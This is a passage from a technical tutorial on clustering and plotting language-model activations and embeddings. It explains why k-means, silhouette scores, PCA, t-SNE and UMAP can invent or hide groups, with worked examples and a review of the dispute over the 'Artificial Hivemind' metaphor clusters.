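The SSE treats all directions and all clusters alike, so the boundary between two clusters lies halfway between their centres. This suits compact groups of similar spread. But if a tight group is centred at 0 and a wider group, with the same number of points and a standard deviation of 3, is centred at 6, the boundary at 3 puts 16% of the wider group in the wrong cluster. The next update moves the boundary farther into the wider group. Schubert lists other cases where k-means does badly, including curved groups and groups that differ only along a direction of low variance.

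### Cutting a bell curve in half

Suppose a set of points follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation σ. It has one peak and no groups. With *k* = 2, k-means cuts it in the middle, and the mean of each half is √(2/π) × σ, or 0.80σ, from the centre. The variance between the two halves is the square of that distance:

2σ²/π, or 64% of the total variance

The two clusters explain 64% of the variance with a silhouette score of about 0.55, so a researcher might well believe they are real.

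With more dimensions, the best cut goes across the direction of greatest variance. Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*, show that the variance left within the two halves is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d²) − 2σ₁²/π

where σ₁² is the largest of the *d* variances. The cut therefore explains 64% of the first principal component's share of the variance. If all the directions have equal variance, that is 64%/*d*, or 32% in two dimensions and 0.64% in 100.

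Dividing *n* points at random into *k* groups explains (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the variance on average, which is 0.004% for 25,000 points in two groups. K-means explains 0.64%, about 160 times as much, on data with no clusters, because it chooses its groups to reduce the variance within them. Goudarzi and colleagues use random partitions of the same points as a baseline in their maths study, but beating that baseline can't show that clusters exist.

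The same arithmetic can make k-means miss real groups. Suppose the activations for many problems form two sharp groups by procedure, with centres 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Topic forms no groups and varies in another direction as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The total variance is 30.

| Where the cut goes | Variance explained | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
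| Between the two procedures | 4.1 | 14% |
| Through the middle of the topics | 15.9 | 53% |

K-means with two clusters divides the problems by topic, and each cluster contains equal numbers of problems from both procedures. A researcher would mistakenly report that the model groups problems by topic, when it actually groups them by procedure.

### Comparing with data that have no clusters

A useful null baseline has to match the real data in the properties, other than clusters, that affect how well k-means can split it. One way is to simulate points from a single Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with the same covariance matrix. The simulated cloud is then as stretched as the real one, so comparing the two helps avoid mistaking a long cloud for two clusters.

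SigClust, a test from 2008, checks whether data could have come from a single Gaussian. The researcher fits a Gaussian to the real data, simulates many datasets of the same size from it, and runs k-means with *k* = 2 on the real and simulated datasets. The index for each dataset is its sum of squared errors (SSE) with two centres divided by its SSE with one. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a lower index than the real data. If the first principal component has 40% of the variance, a single Gaussian gives an index of about 0.75. An index of 0.75 for the real data would therefore be no evidence of clusters, while 0.60 might be.

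A low p-value doesn't prove that there are clusters. In *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014), the null hypothesis is a single Gaussian and the alternative is any other distribution, so a single skewed cloud can produce a low p-value. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, instead simulate from a null distribution that has one peak but needn't be Gaussian.

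SigClust can also miss real clusters. In the example with two sharp procedure groups, the index is 0.47 both for the real data and for a Gaussian with the same covariance, because k-means cuts through the topics in both cases. Chakravarti and colleagues found that the test often has little power in such situations. They propose fitting one Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians to half the data, then checking which fits the other half better. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows that the standard test also can't confirm a split between outliers and the remaining points.

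The covariance matrix is hard to estimate from few texts because, for vectors of 2,880 numbers, it has more than 4 million distinct entries. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) adapts SigClust to data with far more coordinates than points.

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced the *gap statistic*, which both tests for clusters and chooses *k*. The researcher scatters points evenly through a box that covers the range of the data, clusters them, and repeats this many times. For each *k*,

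gap(*k*) = average of log(SSE) on the scattered points − log(SSE) on the real points

The gap statistic rule picks the smallest *k* whose gap is at least gap(*k* + 1) minus a margin for simulation error. If the gaps for one, two and three clusters are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.46 and the margin is 0.03, the rule picks two. It can also pick one, meaning no separate clusters.

The gap statistic can also fail. In Schubert's tests, it recognised a single bell-shaped cloud as one cluster but not a single set of evenly spread points, even though its baseline is evenly spread. In *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011) simulated two groups whose centres were five standard deviations apart. The method found only one cluster when one group was more than about six times as large as the other. In another of their tests, with 100 dimensions,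 the gap kept rising with *k*, so the rule never selected a number of clusters.

The gap statistic also depends on the software used to compute it. According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, the default in a widely used package for the R programming language sums unsquared distances, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues proposed squared distances. Values reported as "the gap statistic" in two papers may therefore be different quantities.

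### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Some researchers run k-means and then test whether the clusters differ significantly. The test almost always finds a difference, because k-means has already grouped the points by how close together they are. Chen and Witten simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points, each drawn from a single two-dimensional Gaussian, and ran k-means with three clusters on each dataset. An ordinary test for a difference between two cluster means gave p-values that were far too small.

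Splitting the data, which helps when choosing a layer, doesn't solve this problem. If we find the clusters in one half of the texts, assign each text in the other half to the nearest cluster, and test only that second half, we have still sorted the texts by position before testing whether their positions differ. Chen and Witten found that the p-values remained much too small.

Their solution is *selective inference*, which calculates the p-value for the difference using only datasets that would have led k-means through the same steps. In one of their examples, with three real groups, two cluster centres were 4.37 apart. They moved the two clusters closer together and farther apart, and found that k-means went through the same steps whenever the distance was above 3.59. The p-value is the probability of a distance above 4.37, given that it is above 3.59 and the true means are equal. If each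 cluster has ten points, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻²¹ for the ordinary test. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends the method to several clusters at once, for use when the researcher has deliberately set *k* high.

The method assumes that every coordinate has independent noise of the same known variance, which is rarely true of activations. It also tests only whether the means differ. If texts ranged smoothly from informal to formal, the two ends would have different means, so the test could correctly reject equality even though the texts formed no separate groups.

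### Choosing *k*

The best possible SSE always falls as *k* increases, so the lowest SSE can't identify the right number of clusters. The *elbow method* plots the SSE against *k* and looks for a bend where the improvement slows down. But the curve also bends for data without groups. For points spread evenly along a line, the SSE falls to 25% of its one-cluster value with two clusters, 11% with three and 6% with four, which looks like an elbow at two or three. Schubert shows that the plots for three clear groups, for evenly spread points and for a single bell-shaped cloud are very similar, and argues that researchers should stop using the method.

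Another common approach is to choose the *k* with the highest average silhouette. *A Comparative Analysis of Clustering Algorithms for Characterizing Surface Ocean Variability* (2026) describes this as standard practice, though the study uses a bend in the silhouette curve instead. The silhouette compares each point's own cluster with the nearest other cluster, so it is undefined for *k* = 1 and can never indicate that there are no clusters. In Schubert's tests, the average silhouette was highest at four clusters for evenly spread points and at three for a single bell-shaped cloud.

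The silhouette score works better when there are real groups. *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) tested it on simulated networks and found that it consistently gave the right number of clusters when they were well separated, but almost never when they were weakly separated. With clusters of unequal size, it often gave too few, because merging two small clusters raised the score. Many silhouettes for activations are close to zero, including the 0.10 to 0.13 that Li and colleagues found for instructions, so the weakly separated case is probably more relevant.

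The best *k* may also lie at the edge of the range that the researcher tried. If someone tries 2 to 12 clusters and 12 has the highest score, the score was still rising when the search stopped, and the limit of the range determined the answer. The search should then go further. One of Schubert's datasets had 25 groups. A criterion called BIC, in its original form for k-means, chose 25 when the limit was 50 but 100 when the limit was 100. (A corrected version chose 25 both times.)

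The silhouette is undefined for *k* = 1, so 2 is the lowest possible result. A best *k* of 2 may reflect two real groups, but it may also reflect a single cut across one broad direction of variation, or a few extreme texts separated from the rest, which massive activations can produce. To test whether there are clusters at all, the researcher needs to compare the score with the best silhouette on simulated data without clusters, using the same range of *k*.

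Sometimes several numbers of clusters are reasonable. For Schubert's 25 groups, 8 clusters gave the largest structural improvement, 21 separated all the groups that didn't touch, and 25 also separated the ones that did. Hawasly and colleagues used 600 clusters for words because earlier work had found 600 to 1,000 workable.

### Why agreement between restarts proves little

K-means can return nearly identical clusters from 20 random starts even when the data has no real clusters, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the clusters are real. Runs agree when one solution has a clearly lower SSE than the others and the algorithm finds it easily. For example, if the data form a single cloud that is much longer in one direction than in any other, nearly every run will cut it across the middle, and the ARI between runs will be close to 1.

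von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the theory for a version of k-means that always finds the lowest SSE. With enough data, its results are stable for any *k*, right or wrong, as long as there is a single best solution. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) gives an example with three groups, two of them close together. K-means with *k* = 2 merges the close pair every time, so the wrong number looks perfectly stable. Conversely, four equal groups at the corners of a square give unstable results with *k* = 2, because a horizontal and a vertical cut are equally good.

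Disagreement between restarts is more informative. If the data have two well-separated groups and *k* is 3, k-means has to split one of them, and the starting centres determine which. *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm* (2009) argues that stability often identifies the right number of clusters for this reason, provided that the groups are well separated and the software chooses suitable starting centres. Instability can therefore be a sign that *k* is too high, but the argument assumes that the groups are well separated, which is often what researchers want to prove by measuring stability.

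### Reducing the dimensions first

Researchers often compress the vectors to 20 or 100 principal components before running k-means. This removes noise and can help a lot, as it did for the averaged GPT-2 vectors that Aharoni and Goldberg clustered. It also makes any clusters look stronger, because the discarded variance no longer counts.

Suppose the vectors form a single Gaussian cloud in which the first principal component has 10% of the total variance, the first 20 have 50% and the first 100 have 78%. K-means with two clusters cuts this cloud in half along the first component.

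| Components kept | Variance explained by the cut |
|---|---|
| All | 6.4% |
| 100 | 8.2% |
| 20 | 12.7% |

The two clusters contain the same texts in every row. The silhouette also changes with the number of dimensions. For a cloud with equal variance in every direction, it is about 0.006 in 100 dimensions and 0.03 in 20, so scores from studies that kept different numbers of components are not comparable.

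The number of components kept can also determine which groups k-means finds. If procedures differ mainly along the 60th component, keeping 100 components preserves that difference, while keeping only 20 removes most of it.

Scaling the compressed vectors to length one adds a further distortion, because a text that the components describe poorly then counts as much as one that they describe well. If one text has a length of 10 in the components kept and another has a length of 2, since most of its variation was in the discarded ones, both end up with a length of 1. Scaling also puts all the points on a sphere, so their distribution can't be Gaussian, and a SigClust test on them could give a low p-value for that reason alone. It is better to simulate the Gaussian data first and then compress and scale them in the same way as the real data.

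### Twelve clusters of an agent's reasoning

In their October 2026 maze study, Okcu and colleagues ran k-means on 25,000 sentence averages, which they had reduced to 100 components and scaled to length one. In describing the method, they don't explain why they chose twelve clusters.

They compared k-means with other clustering methods. HDBSCAN, which left most sentences unassigned, gave clusters that were locally better separated. Among the methods that assigned every sentence, k-means had the highest Calinski–Harabasz score:

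((SSE with one centre − SSE with *k* centres) / (*k* − 1)) / (SSE with *k* centres / (*n* − *k*))

For the same data and the same *k*, a lower SSE always gives a higher score. Since k-means is designed to minimise the SSE, this comparison favours it over methods that aren't. The comparison also doesn't show whether the sentences form clusters. That would need a baseline without clusters, which the researchers don't report.

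The researchers numbered the clusters C0 to C11 because they agreed only weakly with the labels for each sentence's function, and added descriptions only afterwards, partly by reading examples. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, which gpt-oss-20b itself probably produced. When the researchers checked its labels by hand, the label was correct for 91% of the sentences it had labelled as conclusions, but for only 32% of those it had labelled as checking.

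The main use of the clusters doesn't depend on gaps between them. Okcu and colleagues identified the point in each decision after which the model's preferred move no longer changed. C10 accounted for 14.0% of the sentences at that point, compared with 5.9% at matched positions in the same decisions. This is good evidence that the activations there differ from those at other points, even if C10 is only one region of a continuous distribution. Four clusters were also more common where the preferred move changed, whether for better or worse, so the researchers associate them with revising a decision rather than noticing a mistake.

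### Methods that leave points unassigned

Density-based methods instead define clusters as dense regions of points. DBSCAN, the best-known of these methods, counts how many neighbours each point has within a fixed radius. Points with enough neighbours are core points, and core points within that radius of each other belong to the same cluster. Other points join a cluster if they are within the radius of one of its core points, and the rest count as noise. HDBSCAN extends DBSCAN by considering a range of densities and keeping the clusters that persist.

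These methods don't need *k*, and they can find curved groups. With suitable settings, they would also find the two sharp procedure groups that k-means missed, because there are few points between them. But they have their own settings, such as the minimum cluster size, and these affect how many points they label as noise.

Density is also hard to estimate in many dimensions. As Mohajer and colleagues note, the points nearest to and farthest from a given point tend to be almost equally far away, so few regions stand out as dense. HDBSCAN may have left out so many of the maze sentences because most of the reasoning forms no separate groups, or because 25,000 sentences are too few to show groups in 100 dimensions.

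K-means suits questions that require every text to be assigned to a cluster, as in the maze study, and it works on large datasets. Hawasly and colleagues compared it with agglomerative clustering, which starts with single points and repeatedly merges the closest clusters. With 500 GB of memory, the agglomerative method could handle at most about 250,000 words, while k-means handled the full datasets. When both methods clustered activations for the same 245,000 words from a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech, 60% of the k-means clusters consisted almost entirely of one part of speech, compared with 48% of the agglomerative clusters.

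A density-based method is better for supporting a claim that the activations form separate groups, or when many texts may belong to no group. If the groups are roughly oval but differ in size or direction, Schubert recommends a Gaussian mixture model, which estimates a separate shape for each cluster.

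## Drawing the data with PCA

A clustering algorithm can work with thousands of coordinates, but a reader needs a picture. The simplest one plots each text's position along PC1 against its position along PC2. For a text with vector *x*, the two positions are

horizontal = *v*₁ · (*x* − *m*)

vertical = *v*₂ · (*x* − *m*)

where *m* is the average of all the vectors, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are PC1 and PC2, each with length 1. The plot leaves out the text's position along every other PC.

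### What a flat plot keeps

The PCs are at right angles to each other, so the squared distance between two texts is a sum with one term for each PC:

distance² = (difference along PC1)² + (difference along PC2)² + (difference along PC3)² + …

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared differences along each PC. A PCA plot keeps only the first two terms of this sum, and no term can be negative, so two points can't be farther apart on the plot than they are in the full space. If the axes are equally scaled, groups separated by a gap on the plot are at least that far apart in the full space. But points that overlap on the plot may be far apart along the other PCs, so separate groups can look like one.

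The share of the total squared distance between all pairs of texts that the plot keeps equals the share of variance that its two PCs explain. If PC1 and PC2 explain 30% of the variance, the plot loses 70% of the total squared distance.

The lost part may include the distinction the researcher cares about, because PCA doesn't use labels. Suppose the vectors for a set of maths problems have 2,000 coordinates. One coordinate varies with subject matter and another with writing style, each with a variance of 100. The other 1,998 contain noise, each with a variance of 1. In one of these, the half of the problems that need an equation are 2.56 higher on average than the half that need a list of cases.

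If the noise is normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the two averages puts 90% of the problems on the correct side. But the gap adds only 2.56²/4, or 1.64, to the variance of that coordinate, bringing it to 2.64, or 0.12% of the total of about 2,200. Subject matter and style each account for 4.5%, so they become the axes of the plot, and the two procedures overlap completely. In raw activations, PC1 may also reflect little more than massive activations, in which case the plot shows even less of how the texts differ.

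### Training order in Llama

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) reports a real case that resembles this example. The researchers tested whether a model's activations reflect when it learned something. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random alias so that the model's earlier training gave no clues. In one version, they trained the model on half of the people first and on the other half afterwards. They then asked about each alias with a question that had not appeared in training, such as what the alias means, and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 13 of 16.

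On a plot of PC1 and PC2, the two halves overlapped completely. PC1 explained less than 7% of the variance and PC2 less than 6%, and the first ten PCs together explained less than 30%. Yet linear probes could separate the halves, even for people who weren't in the probes' training data. A difference in average activation length doesn't fully explain this, because at one token where the average lengths were identical, a probe was still about 70% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

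In another version, the model trained on six sets of people in turn, and a probe could distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy. When the model instead trained on all the data mixed together from the start, accuracy fell to 50%, so the probe wasn't relying on accidental differences between the sets.

The probe result shows that the activations contain information about training order, which a researcher who looked only at the plot might have missed. It doesn't mean that the two halves form hidden clusters. The difference between them is small compared with the variation in other directions, so k-means would probably miss it too.

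For the six-set version, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also averaged the activations for each set and ran PCA on the six averages. PC1 explained 72% of the variance among these averages and PC2 another 10%, but the same plane contains only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations, which overlap heavily in it. If the sets were equal in size, each average covered about 2,700 people, which would shrink independent variation by a factor of about 50. A plot of averages can therefore show separated points even when the groups are almost indistinguishable by eye in a plot of individual activations.

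The order of the averages is still informative. In their main plot, the researchers used the difference between the first and last sets as the horizontal axis. The averages for all four training runs fell in training order along it, including those for two runs that weren't used to choose the axis. Six points in random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching the training order.

### Two clusters of metaphors

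A PCA plot can also suggest a simpler structure than the data have. A recent dispute concerns a plot in *Artificial Hivemind*, where Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and plotted the 1,250 responses along two PCs. Their caption described "just two primary clusters": a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

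Jiang and colleagues produced the plotted vectors by passing the 25 models' finished responses through text-embedding-3-small, a separate OpenAI model that turns a text into a vector. The plot is therefore evidence about what the models wrote, as represented by a different model, and can't show how activations are organised inside any of the 25. But the same problems arise in reading a PCA plot of either kind of vector.

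The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026), and the technology news site The Decoder repeated its finding of two clusters. The caption describes the responses as clustered by PCA, but PCA only positions the points and doesn't assign them to groups, so the two clusters were identified by eye.

Besides the plot, Jiang and colleagues compared responses to 100 requests and found that a model's 50 answers to the same request usually had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Different models sometimes shared whole phrases, and two versions of Qwen produced the same motto word for word. In an appendix, the researchers acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify the variety in the responses.

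### What the critics found

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the analysis in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics, including love, food and the Internet. They collected 750 responses per topic and used the same embedding model. Jiang and colleagues also gave them 2,150 responses about time from 43 open-weight models. These aren't the 25 models behind the published plot, so Schaeffer and colleagues could test the claim on Jiang and colleagues' data but not on the exact points plotted.

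Schaeffer and colleagues saw more than two groups on the PCA plot for every topic, and about six for time. The first two PCs explained 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model, and reaching 90% took 60 to 110 PCs. In the original paper's data, the first two PCs explained only 18% or 19%, and reaching 90% took 152 or 186 PCs, depending on the embedding model. The original paper hadn't reported how much variance its plot explained.

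These figures show that the plot left out most of the variation, but they don't rule out two clusters. Suppose a dataset has exactly two equal groups in 100 dimensions, and each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. The centres are 10 standard deviations apart along one direction, so the groups don't overlap. That direction has a variance of 26 out of a total of 125. The first two PCs explain 22% of the variance, and it takes 88 PCs to explain 90%. Both figures are close to those for the metaphors.

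The variances of successive PCs are more informative. In this example, the variance drops from 26 for the first PC to 1 for the second, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues found a smooth decline. They accept that a smooth decline is typical of sentence embeddings and claim only that it rules out the data forming a few tight clusters.

They also ran HDBSCAN and two other clustering methods on vectors reduced to 128 dimensions. One of the other two fits a mixture model to unit-length vectors and chooses the number of groups with BIC, a criterion that penalises extra groups. The other, the *spectral eigengap* method, links each response to its 20 nearest neighbours and estimates how many nearly separate pieces the resulting network has.

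| Method | New data, range over 12 topics | New data, time | Original authors' data, time | Original authors' data, 750 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model with BIC | 22–41 | 31 | 42 | 16–18 |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 11 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral eigengap | 4–23 | 14 | 4 | 1–3 |

A second mixture model, fitted to vectors of 256 numbers, found 44 clusters in the full set of original responses. The methods thus produced counts from 4 to 44 for the same 2,150 responses. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore stress that the counts exceed two, and they don't defend any particular number.

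Even that conclusion has stronger support from some methods than from others. The mixture model never produced a cluster count near two, but the critics acknowledge that it can split groups too finely in high dimensions. In one check on the new models, 32, 66 and 67 clusters all scored about equally well. When the critics reduced the original data to 750 responses, the size of their own sample, HDBSCAN and the eigengap method found only one to three clusters in it. The critics attribute this to coarser geometry in the original data, where nearby groups merge.

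On the full original data, three settings that Schaeffer and colleagues call deliberately coarse also gave exactly two clusters. That description fits two of them, which required at least 50 responses per cluster or linked each response to 50 neighbours. But the third ran HDBSCAN on vectors from the embedding model that Jiang and colleagues had used, with a minimum cluster size of 10, which is finer than the 15 in Schaeffer and colleagues' main analysis. Geometry alone therefore doesn't determine the number of clusters.

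### Counting the metaphors

The better evidence comes from the text of the responses rather than from vectors. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was not tested, read each response and record what the response compared time to. A response could count under several headings.

| Time compared to | New data, all 750 responses | New data, 617 responses with one metaphor | Original authors' data, 2,150 responses |
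|---|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Weaving or a weaver | 13.6% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% | 1.3% |

In all three columns, one metaphor is far more common than any other. Weaving, supposedly the second cluster, isn't the second most common metaphor in any of them. The 25 models behind the published plot may have used weaving more often.

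The labels come from a language model, but they are easy to check against the text. In a random sample of 100 responses from each dataset, a second instance of the model, without access to the first labels, gave the same answer about whether a river was present in 100 cases from one dataset and 98 from the other. The many rare metaphors are weaker evidence of variety. In the new data, 132 responses, all from five of the 15 models, listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in these lists. In the original data, a single model that answered with brainstorming lists supplied more than a third of the comparisons.

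Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate an *effective number* of metaphors, which is *e* raised to the power of the entropy of their shares. Two equally common metaphors give 2. The responses that each use a single metaphor give 1.86, but this isn't enough to support the original claim. Two metaphors with shares of 69% and 31% would give the same value, so we need the shares themselves to distinguish two groups from one large group with many small ones.

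### How six groups can look like three

A plot could hide the smaller metaphors, possibly because a plane can show at most three groups at equal distances from each other. If there are more, some have to sit closer together or overlap.

Suppose 80% of responses use a river as their metaphor, 12% a weaver, and 2% each a thief, a sculptor, a candle and a train. Suppose also that responses with the same metaphor have identical vectors, and that the six vectors are all equally far apart. PCA gives priority to directions that separate large groups, because a group with share *p* at a distance *d* from everything else adds *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. With the same *d*, the weaver group would add 0.106*d*² and a 2% group only 0.020*d*².

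In this example, PC1 and PC2 explain 83% of the variance. The river and the weaver each have their own point on the plot, but the other four metaphors (the thief, sculptor, candle and train) share a third, even though each is as far from the others in the original space as the river is from the weaver. In real data, the responses for each metaphor would also be scattered, so a small cluster could easily merge with a larger one.

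A plot can therefore hide some groups even when it captures a high share of the variance, and it can show two clean clusters when that share is low. Nobody has shown that this overlap produced the published picture, but the many rare metaphors in the other datasets make it plausible.

### What is still in dispute

Both teams agree that the responses are highly concentrated. Finding one dominant metaphor instead of two clusters arguably makes the responses about time look less varied than Jiang and colleagues suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of 0.805 between responses from the same model, close to the original result, so newer models' responses weren't noticeably more varied by this measure.

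The critics' main objection to the similarity scores is to the null baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared responses to the same request with responses to different requests, which typically have a cosine of about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if they express different ideas. The critics found that pairs of answers with different ideas had a median cosine of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request doesn't explain all of their similarity.

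A comparison with people is also missing. People have called time a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a common human preference. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three requests but suspected that language models had written most of the responses.

If models could produce only two metaphors, changing the prompt might not help, but if they sometimes produce others, a different prompt could make those more common. The critics tested five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly, and the critics didn't measure the quality of the responses.

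Time was also a favourable example for the original argument. Of the 12 topics, it had the highest average similarity between responses from the same model, at 0.854, compared with 0.741 for food. A plot of metaphors about food might have looked very different.

### What to report with a PCA plot

A PCA plot should state the share of variance each axis explains and the vectors used to compute the PCs. Both are necessary because, in the training-order study, the same plane explained 82% of the variance of six averages but about 1% of the variance of the individual activations. The two axes should also have the same scale, or distances on the plot will be misleading.

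The researcher should then show at least a curve of cumulative variance and a few plots of further components, such as PC3 against PC4. In the example with six metaphors, PC3 to PC5 separate the four small groups that overlap on the first plot. But further plots won't always reveal a distinction. In the training-order study, even ten PCs left out more than 70% of the variance.

Any claim about groups also needs a check in the full space. One way to check groups visible on the plot is to calculate their silhouette score from the original vectors. In the example with two groups in 100 directions, the score is about 0.82 on the plot but 0.18 in the full space, because the plot leaves out 98 directions of variation within the groups. The lower score is still far above the 0.006 for a single round cloud cut in half.

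When labelled groups overlap on a plot, a probe tested on new texts can show whether some other direction separates them. Counting what the texts in each blob contain is also useful. In the data from 43 models, the supposed second cluster contained 71 of the 2,150 responses.

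## Drawing the data with t-SNE and UMAP

A PCA plot shows each text's true position along two directions and leaves out all the others. The two most popular alternatives, t-SNE (introduced in 2008) and UMAP (2018), use every direction but do not preserve true distances. They are designed only to draw each point close to its nearest neighbours in the full space.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, divide both methods into two stages. The software first calculates how strongly each pair of points counts as neighbours, and then arranges the points on the page to match. If a grouping is missing from the neighbour weights, no arrangement can recover it. If the weights contain the grouping but the plot doesn't, the fault lies in the arrangement.

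### How t-SNE works

For each point *i*, t-SNE gives every other point *j* a weight that falls with distance along a bell curve:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²) over all other points *k*)

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points, and σᵢ is the width of the bell curve around point *i*. Dividing by the sum makes each point's weights add up to 1.

The *perplexity* setting determines the width of the bell curve around each point. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the entropy of a point's weights, measured in bits, so a point that spreads its weight equally over 30 others has a perplexity of 30. The researcher picks one value, and the software adjusts each curve until every point has that perplexity. The curves end up narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones.

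Take the four example problems at (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 0) and (4, 3). The coin problem gives the other three these weights:

| Perplexity | Pen (distance 3) | Whole-number rectangles (distance 4) | Long rectangle (distance 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE links each problem only to the other problem on its topic, even though the one that shares its procedure is only a third farther away. No attraction then keeps the money pair near the geometry pair in the plot. At a perplexity of 3, the maximum for four points, the weights no longer depend on distance.

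Point *i* may give *j* a large weight while *j* gives *i* a small one, so t-SNE combines the two. With *n* points in total,

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

On the page, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve. If *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two points on the plot,

*q*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + *D*ᵢⱼ²) / (sum of the same expression over all pairs)

This curve is the t-distribution in the method's name, and it has a heavier tail than a bell curve. A page has much less room than a high-dimensional space, so points at moderate distances would crowd together under a bell curve. Similarity falls to 1% of its maximum when two points are 3 apart under a bell curve of width 1, but nearly 10 apart under the heavy-tailed curve. t-SNE therefore places weakly related points much farther apart, which relieves the crowding and also widens the gaps between groups.

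The software then looks for the arrangement with the lowest loss:

loss = sum over all pairs of *p*ᵢⱼ × ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

The loss is zero if the two sets of weights match and high when close neighbours (large *p*) are far apart on the page (small *q*). The software starts from an initial layout and moves the points in small steps that reduce the loss. In effect, neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other.

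During the first steps, the software multiplies every *p*ᵢⱼ by a constant, often 12. This *early exaggeration* strengthens the attraction, so neighbours gather into clumps before the layout settles. Too little of it can leave parts of the same group stuck on opposite sides of the plot, while keeping it on too long makes the clumps tight and the gaps between them wide.

### How UMAP works

UMAP considers only a fixed number of nearest neighbours for each point, which the researcher sets with *n_neighbors*. Each neighbour gets the weight

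*w*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−(*d*ᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from point *i* to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. The software chooses σᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂(n_neighbors), and every point outside the list gets a weight of 0. With n_neighbors set to 3, the coin problem gives the pen 1, the whole-number rectangles 0.41 and the long rectangle 0.17.

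If the link between two points has weight *a* in one direction and *b* in the other, UMAP combines them into *a* + *b* − *ab*. The link is therefore strong if either point is among the other's close neighbours. For the coin problem, the combined weights are 1, 0.66 and 0.31.

UMAP's loss compares each combined weight *w* with a similarity *v* on the page that also has a heavy tail:

loss = sum over all pairs of *w* ln(*w*/*v*) + (1 − *w*) ln((1 − *w*)/(1 − *v*))

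The first term penalises neighbours that are far apart in the plot, and the second penalises unrelated points that are close together. Calculating the second term for every pair of points would be slow, so UMAP uses *negative sampling*, which pushes each point away from a few others picked at random, as *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2023) explains.

A second setting, *min_dist*, controls how closely UMAP can pack neighbours in the plot. A value near 0 lets them form dense clumps surrounded by empty space, while a value near 1 spreads them out until separate groups may seem to touch. The setting doesn't affect which points count as neighbours, so it changes how the clusters look but not the evidence for them.

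### Too few neighbours or too many

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) applied t-SNE to 500 random points from a single round Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions. The plot appeared to show dramatic clusters at a perplexity of 2, but an almost even spread of points at 30. A very low perplexity can produce clusters from noise because t-SNE then considers so few neighbours for each point that chance differences in distance are enough to decide which points belong together.

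van der Hoorn and colleagues measured the opposite error as well. They used three well-separated groups of 50 points each and calculated how much of the neighbour weight stayed within a group:

| Perplexity | Weight within groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Each group breaks into many small clumps |
| 5 | 100% | Each group holds together |
| 68 | 100% | Every point has links to its whole group |
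| 80 | 92% | Two of the groups start to connect |
| 149 | 37% | Most of the weight is between groups |

The last figure is close to the 33% that would result if every point weighted all the others equally. Any value from 5 to 68 works here, but the range depends on the size of the groups, which the researcher usually doesn't know.

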